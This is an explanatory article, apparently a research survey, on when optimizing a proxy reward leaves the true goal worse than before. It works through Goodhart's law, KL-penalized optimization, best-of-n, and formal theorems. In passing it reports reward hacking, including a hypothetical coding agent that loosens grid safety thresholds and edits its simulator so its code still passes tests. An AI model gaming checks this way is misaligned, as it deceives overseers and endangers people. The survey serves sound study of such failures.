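# When Optimizing a Proxy Makes the Intended Goal Worse Than Before

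## What counts as a reversal

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for a goal that is hard or expensive to measure. Schools use test scores as a proxy for learning, and in the 1970s central banks guided policy by the money supply because it seemed to predict inflation. In artificial intelligence, the proxy is usually a number that a program can compute. A developer may want to know how helpful or accurate a chatbot's answers are, but only careful human checking can determine that. In *Measuring Goodhart's law*, OpenAI describes the usual workaround, which is to train a second model to predict human preferences and then optimize its predictions, taking care not to do so too much.

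Optimizing a proxy often helps the goal for a while. With more optimization, the proxy score can keep rising while the goal stops improving, loses part of its earlier gain, or falls below its level before optimization. The last of these is a reversal. It is a stronger claim than the familiar complaint that people game metrics, and evidence for it is harder to find because one has to know the goal's starting level.

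A *policy* is the rule or model that chooses actions or outputs; for a language model, it assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. The *true reward* is an output's score against the goal people actually hold, and the *proxy reward* is the measurable score that the optimizer tries to increase. The *reference policy*, π₀, is the policy before optimization, and its average true reward is the *starting point*. J(π) denotes the average true reward of a policy π, and Ĵ(π) denotes its average proxy reward, as in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026). Optimization moves from π₀ to a policy π with a higher Ĵ, and the question is how J changes.

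On a *plateau*, Ĵ keeps rising and J stops changing. Wahi describes a production system in which an automated judge approved 23.1% of the system's stated reasons before a prompt revision and 80.0% after it. The new prompt had only steered the system toward words the judge was more likely to approve, and the system's precision at identifying defects did not change. In a *decline from the peak*, J falls from its highest value but stays at or above J(π₀). In a *reversal*, J(π) falls below J(π₀).

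True reward is an idealization. In practice, as Wahi points out, researchers substitute another measure, such as independently written tests or expert review, so any reversal they find is a reversal on that second measure.

The technical literature often doesn't distinguish decline from reversal. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) say that reward hacking occurs when, beyond some threshold of pressure, the true reward is lower than it was at the threshold while the proxy continues to rise. A model whose true reward rises from 50 to 80 and then falls to 75 meets this definition, though it is still 25 points above where it began. Laidlaw and colleagues, by contrast, include the comparison with the reference policy in their definition of reward hacking. Khalaf and colleagues also list four ways the true reward can change as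 pressure grows: it may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the outset, or fall and then rise. A fall from the outset is a reversal at every level of pressure, but a rise followed by a fall is a reversal only if the true reward falls below its starting value. When the true reward falls and then rises, weak optimization does harm that stronger optimization may repair.

### From Goodhart's law to the strong version

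In the early 1970s, central banks targeted whichever measure of the money supply had so far kept the steadiest relationship with national income, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and a property bust could explain part of this, but Goodhart (2018), in *Goodhart's law*, recalls that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that year, Charles Goodhart, a British economist, stated what became known as Goodhart's law, that a pattern found in past data is likely to break down once policymakers try to use it for control. It was a throwaway line based on some limited observation, without deeper analysis. In 1997 the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

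Both sentences are about the measure. The money supply stopped predicting inflation, but Goodhart's law does not settle whether inflation ended up higher than it would have been without monetary targets.

In 2022, machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein went further with a "strong version" of the law, modeled on overfitting. A program trained on a fixed set of examples gets steadily better on those examples but, past some point, worse on new ones. Sohl-Dickstein argued that something similar happens almost everywhere people become efficient at pursuing a proxy. The possible examples included school testing and cash bonuses for scientific papers, though Sohl-Dickstein acknowledged that they might be facile.

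The strong version of Goodhart's law has been stated in two ways. The shorter statement is that effective optimization makes the intended goal get worse, which would be true even if the goal only declined from its peak. The longer one is that the goal ends up much worse than if nobody had done anything, which is a reversal. Ordinary overfitting supports the first claim better than the second, because an overfitted image classifier is worse than it was at its best but usually far better than an untrained one. When the error on new data grows toward infinity, as Sohl-Dickstein reports it often does, the second claim holds too. Even then, the model's capacity matters. In a small demonstration with ten data points, a model with ten parameters fit every point but swung wildly between them, while models with four parameters and with ten thousand stayed smooth. El-Mhamdi and Hoang later made a related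 distinction between a weak Goodhart's law, under which hard optimization becomes useless for the goal, and a strong one, under which it becomes harmful.

### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways the link between a proxy and a goal can fail. These failures differ in whether they can make the goal worse than it was before optimization.

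In *regressional* Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus a random error, so selecting the highest proxy values favors large errors as well as large true values. This happens with every imperfect proxy, but it cannot by itself produce a reversal if the error is independent of the true value. Of any two outputs, the truly better one is then at least as likely to clear any proxy threshold, so the average true value of the selected group cannot be lower than that of the whole. At worst, the goal ends up no better than before. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* examines when this happens and finds that it does not if the error has sufficiently light tails. A commenter there objects that the independence assumption is implausible. Smiles track happiness among ordinary humans, but they would not in a world full of inanimate smiling figures.

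That objection describes *extremal* Goodhart, in which optimization moves into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind speed and height, which follow one relationship near the ground and another above the atmospheric boundary layer. Extremal Goodhart can produce a reversal because outcomes in the new region can be worse than in the old one.

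*Causal* Goodhart arises when someone intervenes on the proxy, or on something connected with it, and the intervention breaks the proxy's connection to the goal. A teacher who alters grades raises the measure without changing learning, which is a plateau. Manheim and Garrabrant say explicitly that in one causal case, where a teacher drills general test-taking skill, the overall outcome need not be worse than without the optimization. For a reversal, the intervention must also harm the goal, as it would if the drilling displaced more valuable lessons.

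In *adversarial* Goodhart, other agents exploit the proxy for their own aims. This can reverse a goal. In the standard story, which may not be true, British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, people bred cobras to collect the reward, and there ended up being more cobras than before.

### Optimization pressure

Whether a proxy fails depends on how hard the optimizer pushes, so experiments need a scale for the push. Training steps will do for a single run. Work on language models more often uses *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler), which measures how far the new policy has moved from the reference. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, define it, for a given prompt, as

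KL(π‖π₀) = average of log[π(y) / π₀(y)] over outputs y drawn from π.

The KL divergence of the new policy from the old one is zero when the two agree. If the new policy always gives an answer that the old one gave one time in fifty, the divergence is the natural logarithm of 50, or about 3.9.

Developers often write this distance into the objective. They look for the policy that maximizes

Ĵ(π) − λ · KL(π‖π₀),

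where λ is the price of moving away from the reference. The solution has a simple form. Take each output's original probability, multiply it by exp(proxy/λ), and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. A large λ leaves the reference policy almost intact. As λ shrinks, small differences in the proxy turn into enormous differences in probability, and in the limit the policy always gives the output with the highest proxy score. This is the textbook picture of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that trains a language model against a learned model of people's preferences. Real training runs only approximate it.

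*Best-of-n* applies pressure with no training at all: draw n outputs from the reference policy and keep the one with the highest proxy reward. Papers usually put its distance from the reference at

log n − (n − 1)/n,

which is about 1.8 for 16 samples and 5.9 for 1,000. Beirami and colleagues prove that this is an upper bound and not, as earlier work had assumed, the exact value. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. However large n becomes, such a model can never get further than log 2, about 0.69, from where it started, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is accurate when the n draws are unlikely to contain the same output twice.

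KL divergence measures how far a policy is from the reference policy, but not in which direction it moved. Wahi compares two small families of policies, one of which reaches a distance of 0.280 from the reference and the other only 0.013. The proxy's larger overestimate occurs in the nearer family, because that family moves probability toward the output the proxy overrates, while the farther family moves probability away from it. Wahi also uses Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, to show that KL limits how much the proxy's average error can change. By the same reasoning, if true rewards lie within a range of width M, their average cannot fall by more than M·√(KL/2), but this limit is often too high to rule out a reversal.

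### An example with three outputs

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives a small numerical example. A model has three possible answers to a prompt, which it gives with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Their true values, read as the chance that the answer is acceptable, are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy is a weighted average of true value (60%) and a spurious feature (40%) that is strongest in the third answer, and its scores for the three answers are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The proxy correctly ranks the good answer well above the mediocre one, but it ranks the rare bad answer slightly above the good one.

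Average true value starts at 0.743. Reweighting by exp(proxy/λ) then gives the following.

| λ | KL from the reference | Share of the bad answer | Average proxy | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 0 | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.05 | 0.47 | 5% | 0.613 | 0.857 |
| 0.01 | 0.91 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 2.30 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| Limit as λ → 0 | 3.91 | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

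The proxy rises all the way down the table. The true value rises, then declines, and falls below its starting point at a λ of roughly 0.0083. The decline from the peak at λ = 0.01 is therefore not yet a reversal, but it has become one by λ = 0.005, where the true value is lower than it was at the start.

Under the reference policy, the correlation between proxy and true value is about 0.88, but this only describes the first step of optimization. Most people would take a correlation that high as a good reason to trust the proxy. As 1/λ grows, the average true value changes at a rate equal to the covariance between proxy and true value under the *current* policy, which keeps changing. Early on, nearly all the change is a shift from the mediocre answer to the good one. By λ = 0.01, the mediocre answer has almost disappeared, and the proxy and the goal rank the two remaining answers in opposite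 orders. The covariance is then negative, so further optimization lowers the average true value. Someone checking the proxy on ordinary outputs would probably miss this, because the answer responsible appears only one time in fifty.

Best-of-n has a similar effect on these three answers. The average true value peaks at about 0.844 with four samples and is below 0.743 with nineteen or more. The usual formula gives a distance of 2.0 between best-of-19 and the reference, but the exact distance is 1.1 because the draws repeat constantly when there are only three possible answers.

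Gans designed the example to end badly. If the bad answer had scored 0.60 instead of 0.64, unlimited optimization pressure would have led to the good answer every time. With finitely many outputs and no ties, the result of unlimited pressure is a reversal exactly when the output the proxy scores highest has a lower true value than the starting average. Proxy error is harmless if it doesn't change the ranking of outputs. In Wahi's example, the proxy overstates every output by the same constant, so it selects exactly what the true reward would.

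Real optimizers stop short of the limit, and where they stop can determine whether the result counts as a reversal. Wahi works through a model with five outputs and a starting true reward of 0.3085. One proxy overrates two rare, poor outputs. Under KL-penalized optimization, the true reward climbs to about 0.666, then falls to 0.398 by the end of the sweep at λ = 0.05. That is a decline from the peak but not a reversal, because it is still above the starting point. At λ = 0.039, the same formula would have given about 0.302, which is a reversal, so a plot that stops early can hide one. Best-of-n, which Wahi runs up to 4,096 samples, peaks near 0.680 and then falls toward 0.100, crossing the starting point at around 87 samples. A second proxy overrates a worthless output that the reference policy already gives half the time, and both methods then lower the true reward from the outset. The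 two proxies lead to different results because their errors are on different outputs.

### Worse than what?

In these examples, "worse" has meant worse than the reference policy π₀. This is the natural default because the optimization produced the difference between π and π₀. Other baselines are also sensible, and the choice can change whether a result counts as a reversal.

Whether a result counts as a reversal can change if the baseline is a random policy, a common comparison for agents that learn by trial and error, instead of the reference policy. In Gans's three-answer example, choosing uniformly at random averages 0.633. The optimized policy at λ = 0.007 averages about 0.692, which is a reversal relative to the reference policy but still better than chance. In Wahi's five-output example, a uniform choice averages 0.38, well above the reference policy's 0.3085. Optimizing the first proxy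 at λ = 0.04 gives about 0.311, slightly better than the reference policy but clearly worse than chance.

A deployed system can also be compared with existing human practice, such as an editor's choice of front page or a doctor's unaided judgement, or with having no system at all. The cobra story uses the second comparison, since the alternative to the bounty was no bounty. The same product can do better than one baseline and worse than another. A feed tuned for clicks might serve its users better than a random ordering of posts and still leave them worse off than having no feed. A chatbot made worse by its last round of training may still be a great help to someone who would otherwise have had nobody to ask.

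Developers train language models in stages, and the result of each stage is the reference policy for the next. A model can therefore fall below its most recent starting point and still be far above the raw model it came from. Losses too small to notice at each stage may also add up to a large loss relative to the first reference policy. A report that the goal "got worse" therefore means little unless the reader knows which starting point it uses.

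### Three views

There are three competing views of when optimizing a proxy leaves the goal worse off than at the start. The first is that this normally happens under strong optimization whenever the proxy omits something people care about, because the omitted things compete with the measured ones for the same limited resources, and a strong enough optimizer uses those resources up. The second is that no result is normal, because the same optimization can improve the goal, return it to where it began or ruin it, depending on how the proxy's errors are distributed, especially at the extremes, and on how they relate to the goal. The third is that reversal is a mistake in reasoning, because an optimizer that treated the proxy as uncertain evidence about the goal, and discounted high scores accordingly, would not choose an action it expected to be worse than doing nothing. The first two views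 differ on whether an incomplete proxy is enough to cause a reversal or whether its errors must also take a particular form. The third differs from both on the remedy. If it is right, better estimation could prevent reversals even if the proxy stays incomplete; if the first is right, preventing them requires a more complete goal or weaker optimization.

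## The view that strong optimization of an incomplete goal ends in loss

King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and he starved because his food turned to gold too. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) treats the wish as an incomplete goal, since it included his desire for gold but left out his desire to eat. The economists Holmström and Milgrom had already described the same problem in ordinary jobs in 1991, when they showed that people with several tasks shift their effort toward the ones that can be measured. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) treats this as the foundational result in this area. Because a worker's hours are limited, extra effort on one task takes time from another. Much of the case for expecting reversals rests on resources being limited in this way.

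### A goal with missing parts

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a state of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute that a person cares about. The person's utility U rises with every attribute. A second function, C, also rises with every attribute, and a state is feasible only if C is at most zero. This shared resource constraint means that all the attributes draw on the same budget of money, time or attention. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

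An agent then receives a proxy that depends on only J of the L attributes (J < L). The agent changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as the constraint allows. U is the true reward, and its value in the initial state is the baseline.

This proxy is better than most real ones because it has no measurement error and rewards only things the person wants more of. Even so, by Theorem 1, if the process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value.

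To prove this, suppose the process has settled on a state where some omitted attribute, say well-being, is still above its floor. Because cost rises with every attribute, lowering well-being slightly frees some of the budget, which the agent can use to raise a measured attribute. The new state is feasible and has a higher proxy score, so the old state did not maximize the proxy. This holds however much the person values well-being and however little the measured attribute gains, because the proxy does not include well-being.

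Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that the final state need not be bad. Suppose utility is x + y, the proxy is x, and a budget keeps x + y at or below zero. Starting from (0, 0), the agent lowers y to its minimum, but x rises by the same amount, so utility doesn't change. An omitted attribute and a shared budget are therefore not enough to leave utility lower than it started; the trade of y for x must also become less favorable as it continues.

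### How large the loss can be

Theorem 2 adds that condition. For every utility level u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u must be compact, which here means closed and bounded. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or undesirable. The x + y example fails this condition because one can move along the line x + y = 0 forever without losing utility.

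If the condition holds, then for any incomplete proxy and any utility level, however low, optimization leaves utility at or below that level as long as the minimum value of an omitted attribute is low enough. The condition is also necessary, because without it an agent can push some incomplete proxy to its maximum while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

The proof uses the same swap as before. By compactness, one of the states with utility of at least u has the highest proxy score among them. Shifting a little from an omitted attribute to a measured one in that state raises the proxy score above this maximum, so the new state must have utility below u. An agent that continues to the highest feasible proxy score therefore also ends with utility below u. The floor matters because the agent cannot make the swap if the omitted attribute is already at its minimum.

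The size of the loss can depend heavily on the floor, as a small change to the two-attribute example shows. If the budget and proxy stay the same but utility is −e^(−x) − e^(−y), each further drop in either attribute does more harm than the last. Utility is −2 at the starting state (0, 0). Optimizing x lowers it to about −20 if y can fall to −3, and to about −22,000 if y can fall to −10. The loss is finite for any particular floor. When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write that utility becomes arbitrarily low, they mean that a low enough floor can make the loss exceed any given amount.

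They also give a more familiar condition that is sufficient for compactness. An attribute's *sensitivity* is its marginal utility divided by its marginal cost, or roughly the utility gained by spending one more unit of budget on it. Compactness holds if utility and cost are both sums over the attributes, marginal cost stays above some positive constant, and each attribute's sensitivity never rises as the attribute grows and eventually approaches zero. This is a form of diminishing returns, which is common enough to make the theorem worrying.

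### A content feed

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a feed that has four attributes: advertising revenue (A), engagement quality (B), content diversity (C) and community well-being (D). Utility is their sum. The squares of the four values can sum to at most 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers optimize A + B. The feed starts with a chronological or random ranking, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume is good for diversity and well-being.

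The table uses illustrative numbers, with all the floors at zero and a start of (3, 3, 6, 6).

| State of the feed | A, B | C, D | Proxy (A + B) | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3, 3 | 6, 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Unused budget spent on A and B | 3.74, 3.74 | 6, 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| Highest utility | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Utility back at its starting value | 6.68, 6.68 | 2.32, 2.32 | 13.4 | 18 |
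| Highest proxy | 7.07, 7.07 | 0, 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, the designers' proxy and utility rise together, because revenue and engagement are the scarcer attributes and are easy to increase. Utility peaks at (5, 5, 5, 5) and then declines. It does not fall below its starting value until the proxy has made about 90% of its possible gain, so a short trial would not reveal the reversal.

The floors at zero limit the loss to 3.9 points. If diversity and well-being could not fall below 2.4, there would be no reversal, although the feed would still end up worse than its best. A more complete proxy also helps. Utility ends at 10 when the proxy includes one of the four attributes, 14.1 with two, and 17.3 with three, which is still slightly below the start.

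That result depends on how good the starting point was. From (2, 2, 4, 4), fully optimizing A + B raises utility from 12 to 14.1.

### What the model predicts

The forum post *Constructing Goodhart* explains why a good start may be the usual case. People have already made the changes that help one objective without hurting another, because hardly anyone objects to those. Only trade-offs remain, so a push on one objective must harm another. The post's example is the old story of Soviet nail factories that made huge numbers of tiny, useless nails because managers judged them by the number they made. If a factory began with a randomly chosen mould, switching to a smaller one might well improve the nails as well as increase their number, but real factories don't begin with random moulds.

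This state is *Pareto optimal*, meaning nobody can improve one attribute without making another worse. Optimizing a proxy from there harms the omitted attributes at once, but it does not guarantee a reversal, since a factory of perfectionists may be making far too few nails. The post also uses the distinction to explain why x looks like a good proxy when the goal is x + y. Raising x helps whenever there is slack in the budget, so people learn to trust the proxy under those conditions and then optimize it under different ones.

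Together, these arguments give a way to predict a reversal before optimizing anything. A reversal is likely if the goal includes something the proxy ignores, if that thing uses the same time, money or attention as what the proxy rewards, and if there is a lot of it to lose. The second condition matters because the agent would gain nothing by reducing an omitted attribute that had its own budget.

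Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first remedy is to require the agent to hold every omitted attribute at its initial value. If the proxy otherwise matches the person's utility, every gain in the proxy is then an equal gain in utility. However, the agent would have to protect many things that nobody has listed.

A proxy that includes every attribute can still fail if it weighs them wrongly. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) describes an agent that buys ingredients and prepares meals for a restaurant. Its goal includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, and it has accurate data on both. Under some weightings, its best plan is still to serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

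### Too little information about what people want

The resource argument is about incomplete goals. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reach a similar conclusion by asking how much information a safe proxy would have to contain.

In the model, an agent chooses a policy, the environment turns the policy into an outcome, and the true reward gives the outcome a value between −1 and 1. Rewards are *consequentialist*, meaning they depend only on the outcome, not on how the agent brought it about. The designer fixes the proxy in advance. The agent then learns exactly how the environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

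Marklund and colleagues compare the result with two baselines. One is the *contemporary value*, V₀, the best average true reward that a policy can achieve if it contains no information about the environment or the designer's wishes. An example of such a policy is an untrained neural network controlling a humanoid robot. The robot will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but does little harm. They think of V₀ as the designer's starting point before deploying any AI.

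The *primordial value*, V̄, is the value that results from fully optimizing a reward function that contains no such information. For example, a superintelligent robot might maximize the output of a random neural network applied to its camera images. It would do everything in its power to produce images that the network scores highly, and a world rearranged for that purpose would probably be a terrible place to live. Marklund and colleagues therefore expect V̄ to be close to zero. They expect V₀ to be far higher, because doing nothing useful is much better than pursuing an arbitrary goal with great skill.

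They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† that lies between these two values. V† is never above V₀, so every such catastrophe is a reversal relative to V₀, though a mild reversal may not be a catastrophe.

Their Theorem 1 gives the least information about the true reward that a proxy must contain if full optimization is to stay at or above the threshold:

information ≥ (1/p) · KL(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2).

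Here σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward in the primordial case. The KL term is the divergence between two biased coins that land heads with the probabilities shown, and it grows as safe outcomes become rarer. Each outcome has an average probability that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, and p, which measures *attainability*, is the highest of these averages.

A toy case shows where the two factors come from. Suppose each outcome is either safe or unsafe, and only one in a thousand is safe. The outcomes are sorted at random into a million groups, and the environment makes only one group attainable. The agent will choose the outcome with the highest proxy reward in that group. The designer must write the proxy without knowing which group will be attainable, so the proxy has to give a safe outcome the highest reward in many different groups. For the agent to choose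 a safe outcome half the time, the designer must supply about 4 bits of information per group, or 4 million bits in all.

Four million bits is half a megabyte, less than many photographs. The requirement becomes impractical only if attainability is much lower or safe outcomes are much rarer. Marklund and colleagues argue that both are true of a coding agent that runs the software for an energy grid. In their example, an outcome is a complete record of future prompts, data and logs, which might take terabytes to specify, and the designer might need a contingency plan with millions or billions of such outcomes. But the bound depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long their descriptions are, so it reaches terabytes per outcome only if almost every possible record describes something unacceptable. That could be true if most possible records are nonsense, though a simple rule might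 then exclude most of them.

In their example of how such an agent might fail, the proxy measures the number of power outages and whether the code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds and then changes the simulator so that its code still passes. Outages become rarer while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. A designer who noticed this could fix it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible failures to rule out in advance.

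### Stopping early

The same model shows that a poor proxy can still be useful. Theorem 3, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law, concerns an agent that receives a KL penalty for moving away from the best uninformed policies. However few bits of information the designer can supply, some proxy within that limit, combined with some level of optimization pressure, gives an average true reward above V₀. The theorem requires only that some of those uninformed policies sometimes do better than others.

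The proxy in the proof is a tiny fraction of the true reward plus a lot of random noise. At zero optimization pressure, true value rises at a rate proportional to how much the uninformed policies differ in true value, because the noise averages out. This is the covariance rule from the three-answer example, applied at the first step of optimization.

Together, the two theorems describe a curve like the feed's, which rises above its starting point under weak optimization and ends below it under unlimited optimization. But Theorem 3 shows only that a suitable proxy exists. It does not cover every proxy a designer might write or give a general rule for when to stop optimizing.

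### How much rests on the assumptions

Theorem 1 assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent and identically distributed. Under this assumption, learning that one outcome is safe gives no information about any other, even one that differs only by a single line in a log file. The assumption also rules out expecting in advance that ordinary-looking outcomes are more acceptable than bizarre ones. People do expect this, and a reward model that learns from human judgments is useful only because it can generalize from the outcomes people judged to other outcomes.

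Marklund and colleagues give a partial answer in their Theorem 2. They assume that outcomes fall into known groups, that all outcomes in a group have the same reward, and that rewards are independent across groups. The bound has the same form, but p is now the chance of reaching a group instead of a single outcome. They argue that grouping may not help, since similar outcomes are likely to be about equally attainable. In the extreme case, the environment is deterministic and each group's outcomes are either all attainable or all unattainable, so p is the same as before.

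The paper's grid example suggests that this case is too extreme. If the coding agent does nothing, the grid keeps running under human management. The agent can therefore almost always reach some outcome in the broad group where the grid works much as it does today, even though it can't reliably reach any particular one. If a proxy could treat that group as a unit, p would be close to one, and the bound would shrink to the KL term alone. The theorem would then no longer show that a safe proxy needs an impossible amount of information, although the proxy could still be unsafe because the agent might find something else that scores higher.

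The results also assume that the objective stays fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the designer can change it, each sufficiently small step improves utility, provided that the agent is efficient and the proxy always contains the attributes with the highest sensitivities. An efficient agent reduces an omitted attribute only to increase a measured one. In the feed, the designers would optimize revenue and engagement until they reached (5, 5, 5, 5), where all four sensitivities are equal, and then stop. The designers have to know which attributes matter most at each moment and act before the agent has gone too far. If the agent may not be efficient, the only safe option in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. Marklund and colleagues likewise recommend that designers keep updating the proxy as the agent works.

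Finally, both models assume an agent that optimizes fully. In practice, developers stop training early or penalize distance from a reference policy, then deploy a system with fixed parameters. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that such a system is not explicitly maximizing its reward when people use it, and they leave open when it would behave as if it were. On the third view, an agent that knew its proxy was incomplete might not optimize it fully at all.

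### A bad policy exists, but does optimization find it?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* when a proxy is safe no matter how the optimizer behaves. They call a proxy *hackable* if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward. If no such pair exists, an increase in the proxy can never reduce the true reward.

Their main result is that unhackable proxies are very rare. If an agent can choose any policy, including ones that act at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. The result also holds among policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy.

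The proof is simplest for agents that can toss a coin at the start and follow one policy or another for the whole run. Suppose a proxy is unhackable and neither the proxy nor the true reward gives every policy the same value. Some policy must then be best by both measures, and another must be worst by both. By changing the odds of the coin, the agent can mix these two policies to match any other policy's true reward, or to match its proxy reward. If the two matches needed different odds, a mixture with odds halfway between them would beat the policy on one measure and lose to it on the other, so the proxy would be hackable. The odds must therefore always agree, so the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

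There are exceptions if the agent has only a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point. If the robot must either always or never clean each room, a proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. If the robot can act at random, the proxy becomes hackable. Always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the bedroom nine times in ten earns an average of 1.9 true points but only 0.9 from the proxy, while cleaning the attic alone earns 1 from each. *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, a plain-language summary of the result, argues that the exceptions probably don't help much in practice, since they essentially come from making tiny changes to the true reward.

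Hackability is much weaker than reversal, though. Suppose the proxy rewards only the attic, and the robot currently cleans the bedroom and the kitchen. The proxy is hackable because it scores cleaning the attic alone higher than cleaning those two rooms, although the attic is worth one true point and the two rooms are worth two. But the proxy gives the robot no reason to stop cleaning the other rooms. It can add the attic and earn three true points.

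Now suppose that cleaning the attic uses a full battery charge, and so does cleaning the bedroom and kitchen together. To clean the attic, the robot must leave the other two rooms uncleaned, and the true reward falls from two to one. The proxy ranks the policies the same way in both cases, but with the shared battery limit, optimization selects a bad policy that was possible before but not chosen.

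A definition that predicts reversal therefore has to compare the proxy's optimal policy with the starting point, as Laidlaw and colleagues' definition does. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates that definition. Under it, a proxy can rank many pairs of policies wrongly and still pass if its optimal policy serves the intended goal at least as well as the reference policy does.

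Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a policy with a low proxy reward and a high true reward as evidence of hackability, even if no optimizer would ever find that policy. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to come across a policy that solves climate change. They write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and experiments such as those of Pan and colleagues are needed to measure how often hacking happens.

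### Rewarding a means as an end

Time can also be the shared resource. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an agent that moves between three states. The common state has a reward of 0. From there the agent can try to reach an intermediate state, which has a reward of −1 per step but leads to a goal state with a large reward. After reaching the goal, the agent returns to the common state, where it usually waits a long time for another chance.

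Suppose the goal is worth 100 points and each attempt to leave the common state succeeds one time in a hundred. The best policy keeps moving and averages 0.97 points per step. Choosing at random between moving and staying averages about 0.48. Suppose also that the proxy equals the true reward everywhere except in the intermediate state, where it gives 5 points because that state is a step toward the goal. Under the proxy, moving through the cycle averages 1.03 points per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 5. The optimal policy for the proxy therefore stays there forever, and its true average is −1, the worst possible. This is a reversal from almost any starting policy, including one that never leaves the common state.

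The error can arise when a model learns rewards from human choices. People who compare two short clips of behavior tend to prefer the one that ends in a promising state. A common training method treats that preference as evidence that the state itself is rewarding. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons of single steps, the method can learn each state's expected future reward instead of its immediate reward. With the numbers above, this substitution also leads to the average of −1.

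They identify two warning signs: the states with high rewards are hard to revisit, and an easily repeated stepping stone has a reward well below average. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent that Ibarz and colleagues trained on a learned reward climbed a ladder on the way to a key and then stayed on the top rung indefinitely. The agent failed to make progress but did not fall below where it began, because waiting on a ladder does not reduce the game score. A reversal can occur only if the stepping stone is itself harmful.

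### Is loss the default?

Maier, Maier and David (2025) make the broadest version of the claim in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. They regard harmful overoptimization as a plausible default for general-purpose AI. They argue that human preferences are too complex to specify fully, so a proxy will always leave out something that matters, and strong optimization will cause large losses in what is left out for tiny gains in the proxy. They add that nobody can tell beforehand when further optimization will become harmful, and conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimization.

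Not knowing where the breaking point lies justifies caution, but it isn't evidence that a particular system will reach it. In the feed, that point came only after the proxy had made 90% of its possible gain, and slightly higher floors would have prevented it. Maier and colleagues rely on omission but also draw on mathematical results about how large a proxy's errors become at the extremes. Some of those results describe proxies that remain useful however hard anyone optimizes them.

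## The view that the outcome depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed

Every proxy score is V + X, where V is the output's true reward and X is the proxy's error. The error is positive when the proxy overrates an output and negative when it underrates one. On the second view, the effect of optimizing a proxy depends on how large the errors can get and which outputs have them, so knowing only that the proxy leaves something out is not enough to predict the effect.

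How large the proxy's errors can get depends on the tail of their distribution. In a *light-tailed* distribution, large errors become rare at least exponentially fast, while in a *heavy-tailed* one they become rare more slowly. If errors are exponential with a mean of 1, an error that exceeds 10 has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of also exceeding 20. For a standard normal distribution, the chance is less than 1 in 10⁶⁵. But if errors follow a power law in which P(X > x) = x^(−2.5), it is about 1 in 6. Since outputs with large positive errors tend to have high scores, these extremes matter far more under optimization than in ordinary use.

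### Selecting the highest scores

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) models optimization as keeping only the fraction α of options with the highest proxy scores, then making α smaller and smaller. In all but one of its theorems, the proxy's error is independent of the true reward, so good and bad options are equally likely to have any given error.

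They call Goodhart's law *weak* when the correlation between proxy and goal within the selected group goes to zero, and *strong* when it becomes negative. In the *infinite* case, the average goal falls without limit. The weak and strong labels describe whether further selection helps, not whether the goal is above or below its starting point.

In the table's example, true reward is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The error has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the proxy has a correlation of 0.945 with true reward in every column. Each entry is the average true reward of the outputs whose proxy score exceeds the threshold.

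| Threshold | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
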